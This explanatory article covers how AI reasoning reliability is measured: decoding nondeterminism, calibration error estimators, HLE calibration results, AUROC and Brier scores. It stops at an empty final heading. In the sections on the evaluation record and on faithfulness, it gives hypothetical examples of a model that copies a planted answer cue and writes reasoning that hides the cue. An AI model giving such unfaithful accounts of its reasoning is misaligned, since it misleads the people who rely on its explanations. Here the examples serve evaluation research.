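# Measuring the reliability of AI reasoning: calibration, faithfulness, consistency and the dispute over single scores

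## What reliable reasoning means and what evaluators record

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Many current models write out working before they answer. The researchers, companies and public institutes that evaluate these models have always counted how many answers are right. They now also measure other aspects of reliability: calibration (whether a model's confidence in an answer matches how often such answers are right), faithfulness (whether the written working led to the answer) and consistency (whether the model does the same thing when someone asks again). All of these measurements start from a file of questions, responses and marks.

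### How a model produces its reasoning and its answer

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. A separate step, called decoding, picks one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. A reasoning model uses this procedure to generate a chain of thought, which is the reasoning text that comes before the answer, and then the answer itself.

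The chain of thought is therefore part of the model's output, not a log of its computation. The model processes both the original question and the written steps when it produces an answer, but nothing in the procedure forces the answer to depend on the steps. So evaluators test for faithfulness rather than assume it.

The picking of tokens is where most of the variation between runs comes from. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-support system with four possible next tokens. "Look up the order" has a raw score of 2.5, "escalate" 1.35, "ask for clarification" 1.0 and "deny the request" −1.0. The probability of token *i* is

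p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the token's raw score and T is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can usually choose. At T = 1 the first option has a probability of 0.637, so a decoder that draws at random from the distribution will pick something else more than a third of the time. At T = 0.5 the same option rises to 0.869, and at T = 2 it falls to 0.453. Setting T to zero would mean dividing by zero, so software usually treats that setting as an instruction to take the highest-scoring token every time. One changed token alters the context for every token after it, and a long chain of thought offers many places for two runs to part.

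Models often give different outputs for the same question at temperature zero, although in theory the output should be the same. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines asked one open model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and more differences followed.

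The texts differed without any random draw because computers round when they add, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. The same request can therefore get very slightly different scores at busy and quiet times, which is enough to swap two tokens that are almost tied. When He's team rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 texts came out identical. The rewritten routines were slower. In a speed test on a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds and the faster of two repeatable versions took 42.

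*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that evaluation suites, and set-ups in which one model grades another, rely on repeatable outputs, which batching undermines. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several chips and batch sizes, and found that the variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but substantial for those between 0.2 and 0.8. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that, at temperature zero, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time and Meta's llama3.1-8b less than a tenth of the time. Both models are small and old by now, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems.

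Evaluators may be unable to set a reasoning model's temperature to zero. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models as agents, meaning systems that use tools and take actions. They set the temperature to zero where they could, but the providers of the reasoning models offered no such setting. For those models, variation between runs may combine deliberate sampling with rounding noise. Agents' results also vary because web pages and databases change between runs, which no model setting can prevent.

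### The evaluation record

An evaluation can produce one record for each question. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared format for these records, designed with feedback from about 150 researchers. The format is a fair guide to what evaluators keep. Each record must identify the model, the run and the question, and include the prompt, the reference answer, the score and whether the response counted as correct. It can also include the reasoning text, token counts, and errors such as refusals and timeouts.

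The format has no top-level field for confidence, so an evaluator who collects it has to store it inside another field. Contributors included a field only if most of them thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score and expected others to be able to report it. The omission therefore suggests that confidence is not yet a routine part of a result.

The table below shows an invented record for one arithmetic question, with the extra fields that calibration, faithfulness and consistency call for.

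| Field | Example | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A train leaves at 14:50 and arrives at 17:15. How many minutes does the journey take? | All three |
| Reasoning text | From 14:50 to 16:50 is 120 minutes. From 16:50 to 17:15 is 25 more. | Faithfulness |
| Answer | 145 | Faithfulness, consistency |
| Confidence | 0.9 | Calibration |
| Correctness label | 1 (the reference answer is 145) | Calibration |
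| Repeated runs | 145, 145, 135, 145, 145 | Consistency |
| Reworded question | A trip starts at ten to three in the afternoon and ends at a quarter past five. How many minutes is that? Answer: 145 | Consistency |
| Question with a planted cue | The original question plus "A colleague makes it 135." Answer: 135, with no mention of the colleague in the reasoning | Faithfulness |

Evaluators have to choose how to measure several of these fields. Rabanser and colleagues got their confidence figures by asking each agent to rate itself after it had finished. Other evaluators derive confidence from the model's outputs, such as the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and the two methods can give different results.

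Errors in the answer key can make correctness labels wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used a customer-service simulation called τ-bench as one of their benchmarks. Other researchers had already found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. Calibration looked clearly better on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set, because a system that is rightly sure of its answer looks overconfident when the key marks that answer wrong.

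The same team ran each task five times and also wrote five paraphrases of it. Five repeats are practical to run, but they are not many. A model that answers a question correctly 80% of the time will still get all five runs right about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and so look perfectly consistent.

### Calibration, faithfulness and consistency

Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration can't be measured from a single record, so to judge the 0.9 in the table, the evaluator has to pool that answer with many others given at similar confidence and compare their average confidence with the share that were correct.

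Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. Evaluators cannot judge it from the text alone, since a fluent and sensible chain of thought may have played no part in producing the answer. They therefore change something, as with the planted cue in the last row, and record how both the answer and the stated reasoning respond. This measurement does not use the correctness label.

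Consistency means behaving the same way across repeated runs, rewordings or logically related questions. The model in the table is consistent across the rewording but not quite consistent across the runs. An evaluator can check consistency without an answer key by comparing the answers with one another, or can use the key to check whether the model succeeds every time or fails every time.

A model can have two of these properties and lack the third. Suppose a company tests a model on multiple-choice chemistry questions, and every question file accidentally includes a note with a guessed answer. The guesses are right 80% of the time. The model copies the guess on every run, however the question is worded, and reports 80% confidence in each answer. It is well calibrated and perfectly consistent, but its chain of thought is not faithful, because it works carefully through the reactions and never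 mentions the note. A chemist reading that reasoning would conclude that the model can do chemistry, when it might fail on questions without the note.

Calibration, consistency and faithfulness are all distinct from accuracy. A model that is right half the time and attaches 50% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, and one that repeats the same wrong answer on every run is perfectly consistent. A model that misreads a timetable, writes the misreading into its reasoning and answers accordingly is faithful but wrong. Rabanser and colleagues illustrate the practical difference by comparing two agents with 60% accuracy. One succeeds on the same 60% of tasks every time, so its owner can learn which tasks not to give it. The other has a 60% chance of success on every task, so its owner can't predict which ones it will fail.

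Rabanser and colleagues accept the objection that good enough models would make these distinctions unnecessary, but only in the limiting case. A system that is always right is automatically consistent, and it is calibrated if it is also always certain. They say current agents are far from that limit on realistic tasks. Faithfulness would need separate measurement even at the limit, because a model could get everything right and still write reasoning that had nothing to do with its answers.

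Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, set a wider standard. They define the reliability of reasoning as the probability that, under stated conditions, repeated requests produce conclusions whose reasoning is sound, draws on checked sources, covers the constraints of the task and does not contradict itself when the system claims certainty. By this standard, a right answer after an invalid argument counts as a failure, and declining to answer because the argument has a gap counts as a success. The standard is attractive, but it includes soundness, which is separate from faithfulness. A model might write out a valid proof that it did not use, or accurately record a bad argument that it did use.

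### Reliability of a system and reliability of a test

Two fields that study this subject use the word "reliability" differently. In engineering, it is a property of the system. The classical definition, which Rabanser and colleagues discuss, is the probability that a system does its job without failing, over a stated period and under stated conditions. They do not think this definition fits AI agents yet, because nobody has agreed what counts as a failure when an agent reaches the right result by an unsafe route, and nobody can list in advance the requests and web pages an agent will encounter. They use measures of behaviour as a working substitute for the classical definition.

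In psychometrics, the science of psychological and educational testing, reliability is a property of the test. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists the usual forms: a test should give similar results when someone takes it twice, when someone takes an equivalent version, and across items meant to measure the same thing. Noise in a test also limits how strongly its scores can be expected to correlate with other measures. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a test whose scores on two occasions correlate at only 0.40. The test's expected correlation with even a perfectly measured outcome is at most √0.40, or about 0.63.

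From here on, "reliability" has its engineering sense of dependable behaviour by the AI system. This is easy to confuse with the psychometric sense, which concerns the measurement, because asking the same question twice can test both. A psychometrician treats a changed answer as measurement error, while someone studying consistency treats it as the finding. A well-built test can consistently show that a model is erratic, and a badly specified test can give different scores to a model that has not changed. Batzner and colleagues cite LLaMA 65B, which scored both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a widely used exam of general knowledge, because different evaluation programs administered the exam.

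A perfectly repeatable test may also measure the wrong thing. A score has construct validity if it measures the property it is named after. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out this idea in 1955 for traits that nobody can observe directly, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats language models' capabilities as such traits. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) argues that construct validity matters most for abstract abilities such as reasoning. A score has predictive validity if it predicts an outcome that someone measures separately, such as the error rate in use. A score can have construct validity without predictive validity. For example, it may measure calibration on exam questions very well but not help predict calibration on customers' questions.

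Few people who choose or regulate AI systems will read thousands of records, so a composite score, which combines several measures into one number, is useful for comparing systems quickly. But the chemistry model with its unmentioned note could get the same score as a model that is faithful but erratic, and the two need different precautions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) adds that evaluators routinely discard the individual records once they have computed the totals. Without those records, nobody can check whether a rising score reflects better ability, leaked questions or a test that has become too easy. Professional standards in educational testing call for evidence about a test's internal structure before anyone treats a single total as a meaningful summary. Such evidence is at least as important for a reliability score. Someone has to establish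 what information is lost when the records are reduced to one number, whether the convenience is worth the loss, and whether systems with better scores make fewer mistakes, or at least more predictable ones, once people start to use them.

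## Calibration error: comparing confidence with accuracy

To measure calibration, an evaluator needs to know how confident the model was in each answer and whether the answer was right. The benchmark usually supplies the correctness label. Measuring confidence takes more work, because there are several ways to do it.

### Where the confidence figure comes from

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a percentage along with its answer. Researchers call this verbalized confidence. It works on almost any task, but the wording of the request can change the number. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) adds that this method doesn't separate whether the model has any internal signal of its uncertainty from whether it puts that signal into words accurately.

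An evaluator with access to token probabilities can instead multiply the probabilities of an answer's tokens to get the probability of the whole answer. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so evaluators often take its T-th root for an answer of T tokens. They also have to decide which tokens count as the answer, even on multiple-choice questions. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, added up the probabilities of "A", "A.", "A)", "a" and similar variants before comparing the options.

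Another method is to run the question several times and use the share of runs that agree as the confidence. In the invented train-journey record, the model stated 0.9 confidence but gave 145 minutes in four runs out of five, so this method would put its confidence at 0.8. A person or another model can also score how sure the text sounds. Hedging is hard to turn into a number, but it is often the only sign of confidence users see.

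In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) compared several of these sources on the same chains of thought. They calculated three confidence figures for each reasoning step. The first came from the token probabilities. The second also used the model's internal activations and carried forward doubt about earlier steps. For the third, they had the model continue ten times from the same point and counted how many continuations were consistent with the original step. A separate model scored how decisive the wording was.

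On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard expert-written questions, the open reasoning model QwQ-32B had an average confidence of 0.61 when measured by token probabilities, 0.82 by activations and 0.70 by resampling. It answered 11% of the questions correctly, and its wording scored 0.55 for decisiveness. The gaps between these averages partly reflect arbitrary scales, since the token-based figure is a raw score divided by eight and capped at 1. Rank correlations are a fairer comparison. Across models and tasks, the correlation between how decisive a step sounded and how confident the model was came to 0.45 with token probabilities, 0.21 with activations and 0.16 with resampling. From the same text, one evaluator could therefore conclude that a model's wording follows its confidence moderately well, and another that it hardly does.

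Training can also widen the gap between these sources of confidence. Gani and colleagues compared an ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B with one trained on long chains of thought. On graduate-level science questions, decisiveness was 0.80 for the ordinary version and 0.46 for the reasoning version, while activation-based confidence was slightly higher for the reasoning version, at 0.89 compared with 0.84. The reasoning version therefore sounded more hesitant but was no less confident by the activation-based measure. None of these figures is the probability that the final answer is right, so the study can't show which source is best calibrated. But a calibration result is hard to interpret unless the evaluator says which source of confidence was used.

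### From records to a calibration error

A reliability diagram is the usual way to show calibration. The evaluator groups answers into bins by confidence and plots the share of correct answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

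Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here B_m is the m-th bin, |B_m| is the number of answers in it, N is the total number of answers, acc is the share of the bin's answers that were right, and conf is their average confidence. The formula averages the absolute gap between accuracy and confidence across bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Weather forecasters studied calibration long before machine learning researchers did. ECE became a standard measure for neural networks after Guo and colleagues used it in 2017 to show that the deep classifiers of the time were overconfident.

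Suppose a model gives ten answers at 0.9 confidence, of which seven are right, and ten at 0.6, of which eight are right.

| Binning | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bins: high confidence | 10 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Two bins: low confidence | 10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| One bin | 20 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

With two bins, the ECE is ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0.20 = 0.20. With one bin it is 0, because the overconfident answers cancel out the underconfident ones. A user would be badly misled by that zero, since this model is right less often when it is more sure. (AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, would expose the problem.)

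### How bins and sample size change the result

*Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) works through an example of nine predictions with confidences from 0.51 to 0.92. With five bins of equal width, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10. With ten, the same predictions give an ECE of 0.18 or 0.24, depending on whether a prediction at exactly 0.70 goes into the bin below or the bin above.

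Nine predictions are too few for a serious test, but larger tests have the same problem when their bins contain few answers. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at 80% confidence. On average eight will be right, but in a particular test it might be six or ten, and ECE counts either difference as error. Chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.10 between confidence and accuracy, which falls to about 0.03 with 100 answers in the bin and 0.01 with 1,000. Having few answers per bin therefore raises the ECE, although bins that cover a wide range of confidence can lower it because errors within them cancel out.

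Current models make this worse by reporting high confidence in most of their answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, asked each model for its confidence from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol rated almost every answer between 90 and 100. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spread its ratings more widely, but in one condition its lowest bin, from 0 to 59, held a single answer. When nearly every answer falls into one bin, ECE is little more than the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy. That difference is useful, but it doesn't show whether an answer rated 99% is more likely to be correct than one rated 91%.

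### Repairs

An easy improvement is to give every bin the same number of answers instead of the same width. If most answers have confidence between 0.9 and 1, most of these equal-mass bins fall in that range. Pavlovic reports that they have lower bias than equal-width bins, but the evaluator still has to choose how many to use.

ECE-sweep, which Roelofs and colleagues proposed in 2022, chooses the number of bins automatically. It keeps adding equal-mass bins as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next as confidence rises. In Pavlovic's example, three bins would have accuracies of 1/3, 1 and 2/3, so the sweep stops at two bins and gives an ECE of about 0.05. The method assumes that higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. In the twenty-answer example, accuracy falls as confidence rises, so the sweep would fall back to one bin and report an ECE of zero. This is a serious weakness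 if the evaluator is worried about models that are less accurate when they are more confident.

Smoothed estimators replace bins with weighted averages. They estimate the accuracy at each confidence level from answers with similar confidence, giving more weight to the closest ones. The width of the range they average over matters in much the same way as the width of a bin, although some versions set it automatically.

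*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, called variational estimation. If a model's confidence is off, a correction learned from some of its answers should work on others. V-ECE therefore trains a recalibrator on part of the data and tests it on the rest. For the ordinary absolute calibration error, only the direction of the correction counts. In the twenty-answer example, a good recalibrator would learn that 0.9 is too high and 0.6 too low. If fresh answers followed the same pattern, accuracy in both groups would differ from stated confidence by 0.2 in the predicted direction, giving an estimate of 0.20. If the recalibrator got a direction wrong, that group's gap would count as negative and lower the estimate.

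V-ECE is therefore no higher than the true error on average, whereas noise inflates the binned ECE. This makes V-ECE useful for showing that a model is miscalibrated, since small bins can't explain a high result. Berta and colleagues tested it on semi-synthetic tasks where they knew the true error, and it was among the most accurate of 17 estimators for problems with two outcomes, such as right and wrong.

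### What no estimator can guarantee

Better estimators cannot remove all of the error in measuring calibration. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) shows this for the squared calibration error, the average of (accuracy at a given confidence − that confidence)². If a model's confidence can take any value in some small range around c, then for every estimation method and any number of collected answers, there are possible cases in which the method's average estimate is wrong by roughly c(1 − c)/2 or more. Around c = 0.5, that is 0.125.

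A test will almost never contain two answers with exactly the same confidence. If the only answer at 0.5137 is right, the model might be right half the time at that confidence, or every time. The evaluator therefore has to pool that answer with neighbours at 0.51 and 0.52, which helps only if accuracy is similar across them. Without an assumption of this kind, no sample size is large enough to estimate calibration error reliably for every model, although some estimators do converge to the correct value for any one fixed model as the sample grows.

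The theorem applies to confidences that vary continuously, as token probabilities do. A model that states whole percentages has only 101 possible values, so an evaluator could in principle collect enough answers at each, but the model may state 95% constantly and 40% only once.

Chatterjee and Barber propose measuring something slightly different, which they call rankECE. The evaluator sorts the answers by confidence, calculates each answer's residual (1 or 0 for right or wrong, minus the confidence), multiplies neighbouring residuals together and averages the products:

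rankECE = (1/n) · Σ_i (y_i − c_i)(y_{i+1} − c_{i+1})

If the model is calibrated, the residuals average zero, and so do the products of neighbouring residuals. If it is right 70% of the time at confidences near 0.9, neighbouring residuals both average −0.2 and their product averages 0.04, which is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. rankECE requires no bins. Its expected value never exceeds the true squared error, and with four or more answers it is zero only for a perfectly calibrated model. It falls far below the true error only when accuracy varies sharply between neighbouring confidence levels. The basic formula assumes no tied confidences, but the paper includes an extension for ties, which confidences stated as percentages would certainly need.

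An evaluator can estimate rankECE without assumptions about the model, but the guarantee is loose. With 2,500 answers, the published bound guarantees only that the estimate is within about 0.06 of its expected value with 95% probability. That margin is larger than the effect of a constant 20-point gap between confidence and accuracy, which is 0.04 because rankECE uses a squared scale. Typical estimation errors may be much smaller than the worst case, and the paper's experiments are encouraging, but its real-data tests used sentiment in Amazon and Yelp reviews rather than answers from the most capable language models.

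### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

HLE has produced the best-known calibration figures for frontier models. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, asked each model to state its confidence from 0% to 100% and calculated a root mean square (RMS) calibration error. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), which applies the same measure to proofs in theoretical computer science, gives the formula:

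RMS calibration error = √( Σ_k (|B_k| / N) · (acc(B_k) − conf(B_k))² )

RMS calibration error squares the gaps, which gives more weight to large ones. If a tenth of the answers are in a bin with a gap of 0.5 and the rest are perfectly calibrated, the ECE is 0.05 but the RMS error is 0.16. An RMS figure from one report is therefore not comparable with an ECE from another.

The eight models in the original HLE paper had RMS calibration errors of 73% to 89%, with accuracies between 2.7% and 13.4%. By August 2025, the errors on Scale AI's leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), ranged from 34% to 89%. The most accurate model there answered 25% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 50%.

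These numbers exaggerate how overconfident models are in general. The organisers accepted a question for review only if several frontier models had failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, had done no better than chance. A model that is well calibrated on ordinary exams will look overconfident on questions selected because similar models got them wrong.

Phan and colleagues also took high calibration error as a sign of hallucination, in which a model confidently invents answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) rejects calibration error as a measure of hallucination, using two extreme cases. A model that invents every answer with 0% confidence has no calibration error, while one that answers everything correctly with 0% confidence has an error of 100%.

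### When the answer key is wrong

Errors in the answer key distort measured calibration. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 90 right, but the key incorrectly marks ten of those 90 as wrong. The evaluator will record 80% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.10 for a perfectly calibrated model. If the model had been underconfident, the same ten errors could have made it look better calibrated than it was.

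Rabanser and colleagues saw this effect when they removed the faulty τ-bench tasks. Measured accuracy rose, and calibration, measured as binned ECE, improved more noticeably than any other reliability measure. Consistency did not reliably improve, which makes sense because an agent that gives the same good answer five times gets five identical marks, even if the answers are all marked wrong.

HLE has a similar problem on a larger scale. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions, confirmed 668, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. They then ran frontier models five times on the text-only questions before and after the revisions, and calculated RMS error from the models' stated confidence with the official HLE code. The last column of the table covers only questions where the team changed the problem or the answer.

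| Model | Accuracy, original → revised (%) | RMS error, original → revised (%) | RMS error on changed questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 → 47 | 40 → 32 | 59 → 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33 → 43 | 45 → 36 | 63 → 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30 → 39 | 55 → 46 | 70 → 39 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40 → 48 | 56 → 49 | 74 → 45 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25 → 36 | 56 → 46 | 70 → 28 |
| Qwen3 Max | 30 → 38 | 66 → 57 | 79 → 44 |
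| Grok 4.1 | 20 → 29 | 73 → 63 | 83 → 47 |

For every model, calibration error on the whole set fell by about as many points as accuracy rose, as one would expect if the models' confidence hardly changed and more of their answers counted as right under the revised key. This also makes the apparent progress since early 2025 harder to interpret, because when a model is overconfident nearly everywhere, getting more questions right will lower its calibration error even if it is no better at judging its own answers.

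The revised figures also need some caution, because Zhai and colleagues used answers from frontier models as part of the evidence for which questions were faulty. This could bias the new answer key towards answers that models tend to give. But human experts made the final decisions, and a drop from 63% to 28% on the changed questions is too large to dismiss. Even after revision, the best calibrated of these models had a calibration error of 32%.

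### Other recent measurements

OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models than the ones in the table, but the evidence on those is patchier. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* found that the models it audited routinely stated 90–100% confidence but were right far less often. It binned answers by stated confidence and compared each bin's average confidence with its accuracy, without squaring the difference. Its plot of confidence on wrong answers omits 14 that had no usable confidence number. This is reasonable, but the models may fail to state a number more often when something has gone wrong.

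Rabanser and colleagues got more encouraging results in their agent tests, which included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. They measured calibration using self-rated confidence and binned ECE, and found that it had improved noticeably in recent models and was particularly good in Claude models. Agents tended to be somewhat less well calibrated on harder tasks.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) ranked 15 models by the Brier score, which reflects discrimination as well as calibration. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.103, although Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate. Much of the error came from questions designed to be unknowable. On these, models tended to report 25% confidence, as if they were guessing, but were right much more often than that. Models can therefore be underconfident as well as overconfident, but an HLE score shows little of this underconfidence because the questions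 are so hard.

### Whether every benchmark should report calibration

The companies that build these models rarely publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration. The researchers describe their review as illustrative and say they may have missed isolated cases. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include calibration, and showed that training on human feedback had made it worse.

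Advocates of calibration scores argue that every benchmark result should include one, and that reviewers should treat its absence as a flaw in the method. Two models that are each right 90% of the time are not equally useful if only one of them flags its likely mistakes. Researchers also rely on confidence when they use one model to grade another, generate training data or choose which examples to label, usually without checking whether it tracks accuracy. And developers tend to improve what they measure, so calibration may suffer if they don't measure it. Moore and colleagues give some support to this worry. Across 30 small open models, they found that the versions trained to follow instructions were significantly worse calibrated than the base versions. They took confidence from token probabilities and measured calibration error with ECE-sweep, so the result may not carry over to the confidence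 percentages that frontier models state.

The proposal would be easy to adopt for multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code, where an answer is plainly right or wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say that most benchmarks already provide both confidence and correctness. That seems optimistic, because the shared record format of Batzner and colleagues has no top-level field for confidence. Still, asking a model for its confidence as a percentage takes little effort.

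A leaderboard column that reported only expected calibration error (ECE) would be easy to misuse. A developer could bring ECE close to zero by training a model to state its average accuracy every time, and two leaderboards could get different numbers from the same answers by choosing different bins. Evaluators would need to report how they obtained the model's confidence and which estimator they used, and release the individual records so that others could recalculate the ECE. Calibration is harder to measure for essays, advice and other open-ended work, because many different responses can be acceptable and a response can be partly right. Evaluators would first have to agree on what the model is supposed to be confident about.

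## Separating right answers from wrong ones: AUROC, the Brier score and penalties for errors

A user can't tell from a low calibration error which answers to trust. Suppose two hypothetical models, Flat and Sharp, each get 70% of their answers right. Flat always states a confidence of 0.7, while Sharp states 0.95 when it is right and 0.30 when it is wrong.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
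|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 70% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Sharp | 70% | 0.125 | 1 | 0.029 |

Flat has a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, because it gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and 70% of them are right. Sharp's confidence is 0.05 too low on its right answers and 0.30 too high on its wrong ones, so its ECE is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.125. Sharp is still more useful despite its worse ECE, because a user could remove every mistake by discarding the answers marked 0.30. Flat's user can't tell which three answers in ten are wrong.

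### AUROC

AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If every right answer is paired with every wrong one, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. For example, if a model's right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and its wrong answers have 0.7 and 0.5, there are six pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in all but one (0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

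All of Flat's pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. Ties are easy to mishandle. The formula Rabanser and colleagues print for their agent tests counts only outright wins, so read literally it would give Flat an AUROC of 0. Ties are common when models rate themselves in round percentages, so evaluators should say how they count them.

AUROC also shows a problem with the model from the earlier twenty-answer example. The model's ECE was zero with a single bin, but its AUROC is 0.43, which is worse than guessing.

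AUROC uses only the order of the confidences, so it doesn't measure whether they match the model's actual accuracy. If Sharp divided all its confidences by ten, it would state 9.5% on answers that are always right, and its AUROC would still be 1. AUROC also depends on the mix of questions. A test that combines very easy questions with nearly impossible ones will give a high AUROC to any model that is more confident on the easy ones, even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones among the hard questions. When a model is very accurate, its AUROC depends on a few mistakes. If it gets 95 of 100 questions right, there are only five wrong answers to compare with the rest.

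### The Brier score and honest confidence

The Brier score, which reflects both calibration and discrimination, is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) · Σ_i (c_i − y_i)²

Here c_i is the confidence in answer i, and y_i is 1 if that answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. A model that always gives a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever its accuracy, and one that always gives a confidence of 1 and is always wrong scores 1.

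The squaring makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets its best expected score by stating the true probability that it is right. If that probability is p and the model states c, the expected score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model's choice of c affects only (c − p)², which is smallest when c = p. If p is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, stating 0.9 gives 0.25 and stating 1 gives 0.30.

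Other reasonable-looking formulas don't have this property. Suppose an evaluator averaged the absolute difference between confidence and outcome instead of the squared difference. If p is 0.7, honestly stating 0.7 would have an expected penalty of 0.42, and claiming certainty would cut it to 0.30. Training a model on that score would teach it to exaggerate. ECE isn't a proper scoring rule either, since Sharp could get a perfect ECE by stating 0.7 every time, as Flat does.

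### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

If the evaluator groups the answers by stated confidence, the Brier score splits into three terms:

Brier = calibration − resolution + uncertainty

- Calibration = Σ_k (n_k/N) · (c_k − a_k)², the average squared gap between each group's confidence c_k and its accuracy a_k.
- Resolution = Σ_k (n_k/N) · (a_k − a)², which measures how far the groups' accuracies spread out from the overall accuracy a.
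- Uncertainty = a(1 − a), which depends only on the overall accuracy.

Here n_k is the number of answers in group k and N is the total. A high calibration term means bad calibration. The split is exact if all the answers in a group have the same confidence, and approximate if the groups are wide bins.

The table adds a third invented model, Timid, which is also right 70% of the time. It states a confidence of 0.7 on half of its answers, and 90% of those are right. It states 0.3 on the other half, and 50% of those are right.

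| Model | Calibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Sharp | 0.029 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.029 |
| Timid | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Flat and Timid have the same accuracy and the same Brier score (0.21), but that score alone doesn't show that they need different treatment. Timid's confidence is generally higher for right answers than for wrong ones (its AUROC is 0.74), but too low for both. Adding 0.2 to all its confidences would lower its Brier score to 0.17. No such adjustment would help Flat, because its confidence carries no information about which answers are right.

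The uncertainty term causes a different problem. Suppose a model's confidence in every answer equals its overall accuracy on the test, so its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score is 0.25 if it gets half the questions right, and 0.0475 if it gets either 95% or 5% right. Brier scores from tests of different difficulty are therefore not comparable, and a good score may come from a very easy or very hard test. The best Brier score on ConfidenceBench, 0.103, is about what a model would get if it were right 88% of the time and gave 88% confidence for every answer.

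Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's predictability solely as one minus the Brier score. They describe their reliability metrics as independent of raw accuracy, but this one depends on it. If an agent always stated its average accuracy as its confidence, improving from 50% to 95% accuracy would raise its predictability from 0.75 to 0.95, even if it got no better at recognising its own failures.

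One remedy, which weather forecasters use, is the skill score 1 − Brier/(a(1 − a)), where a is the average accuracy. It compares the model with one that states a as its confidence every time. This removes much of the effect of difficulty, but the score becomes unstable when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. It also still can't separate Flat from Timid, which both get 0, while Sharp gets 0.86.

### When the measures disagree on real models

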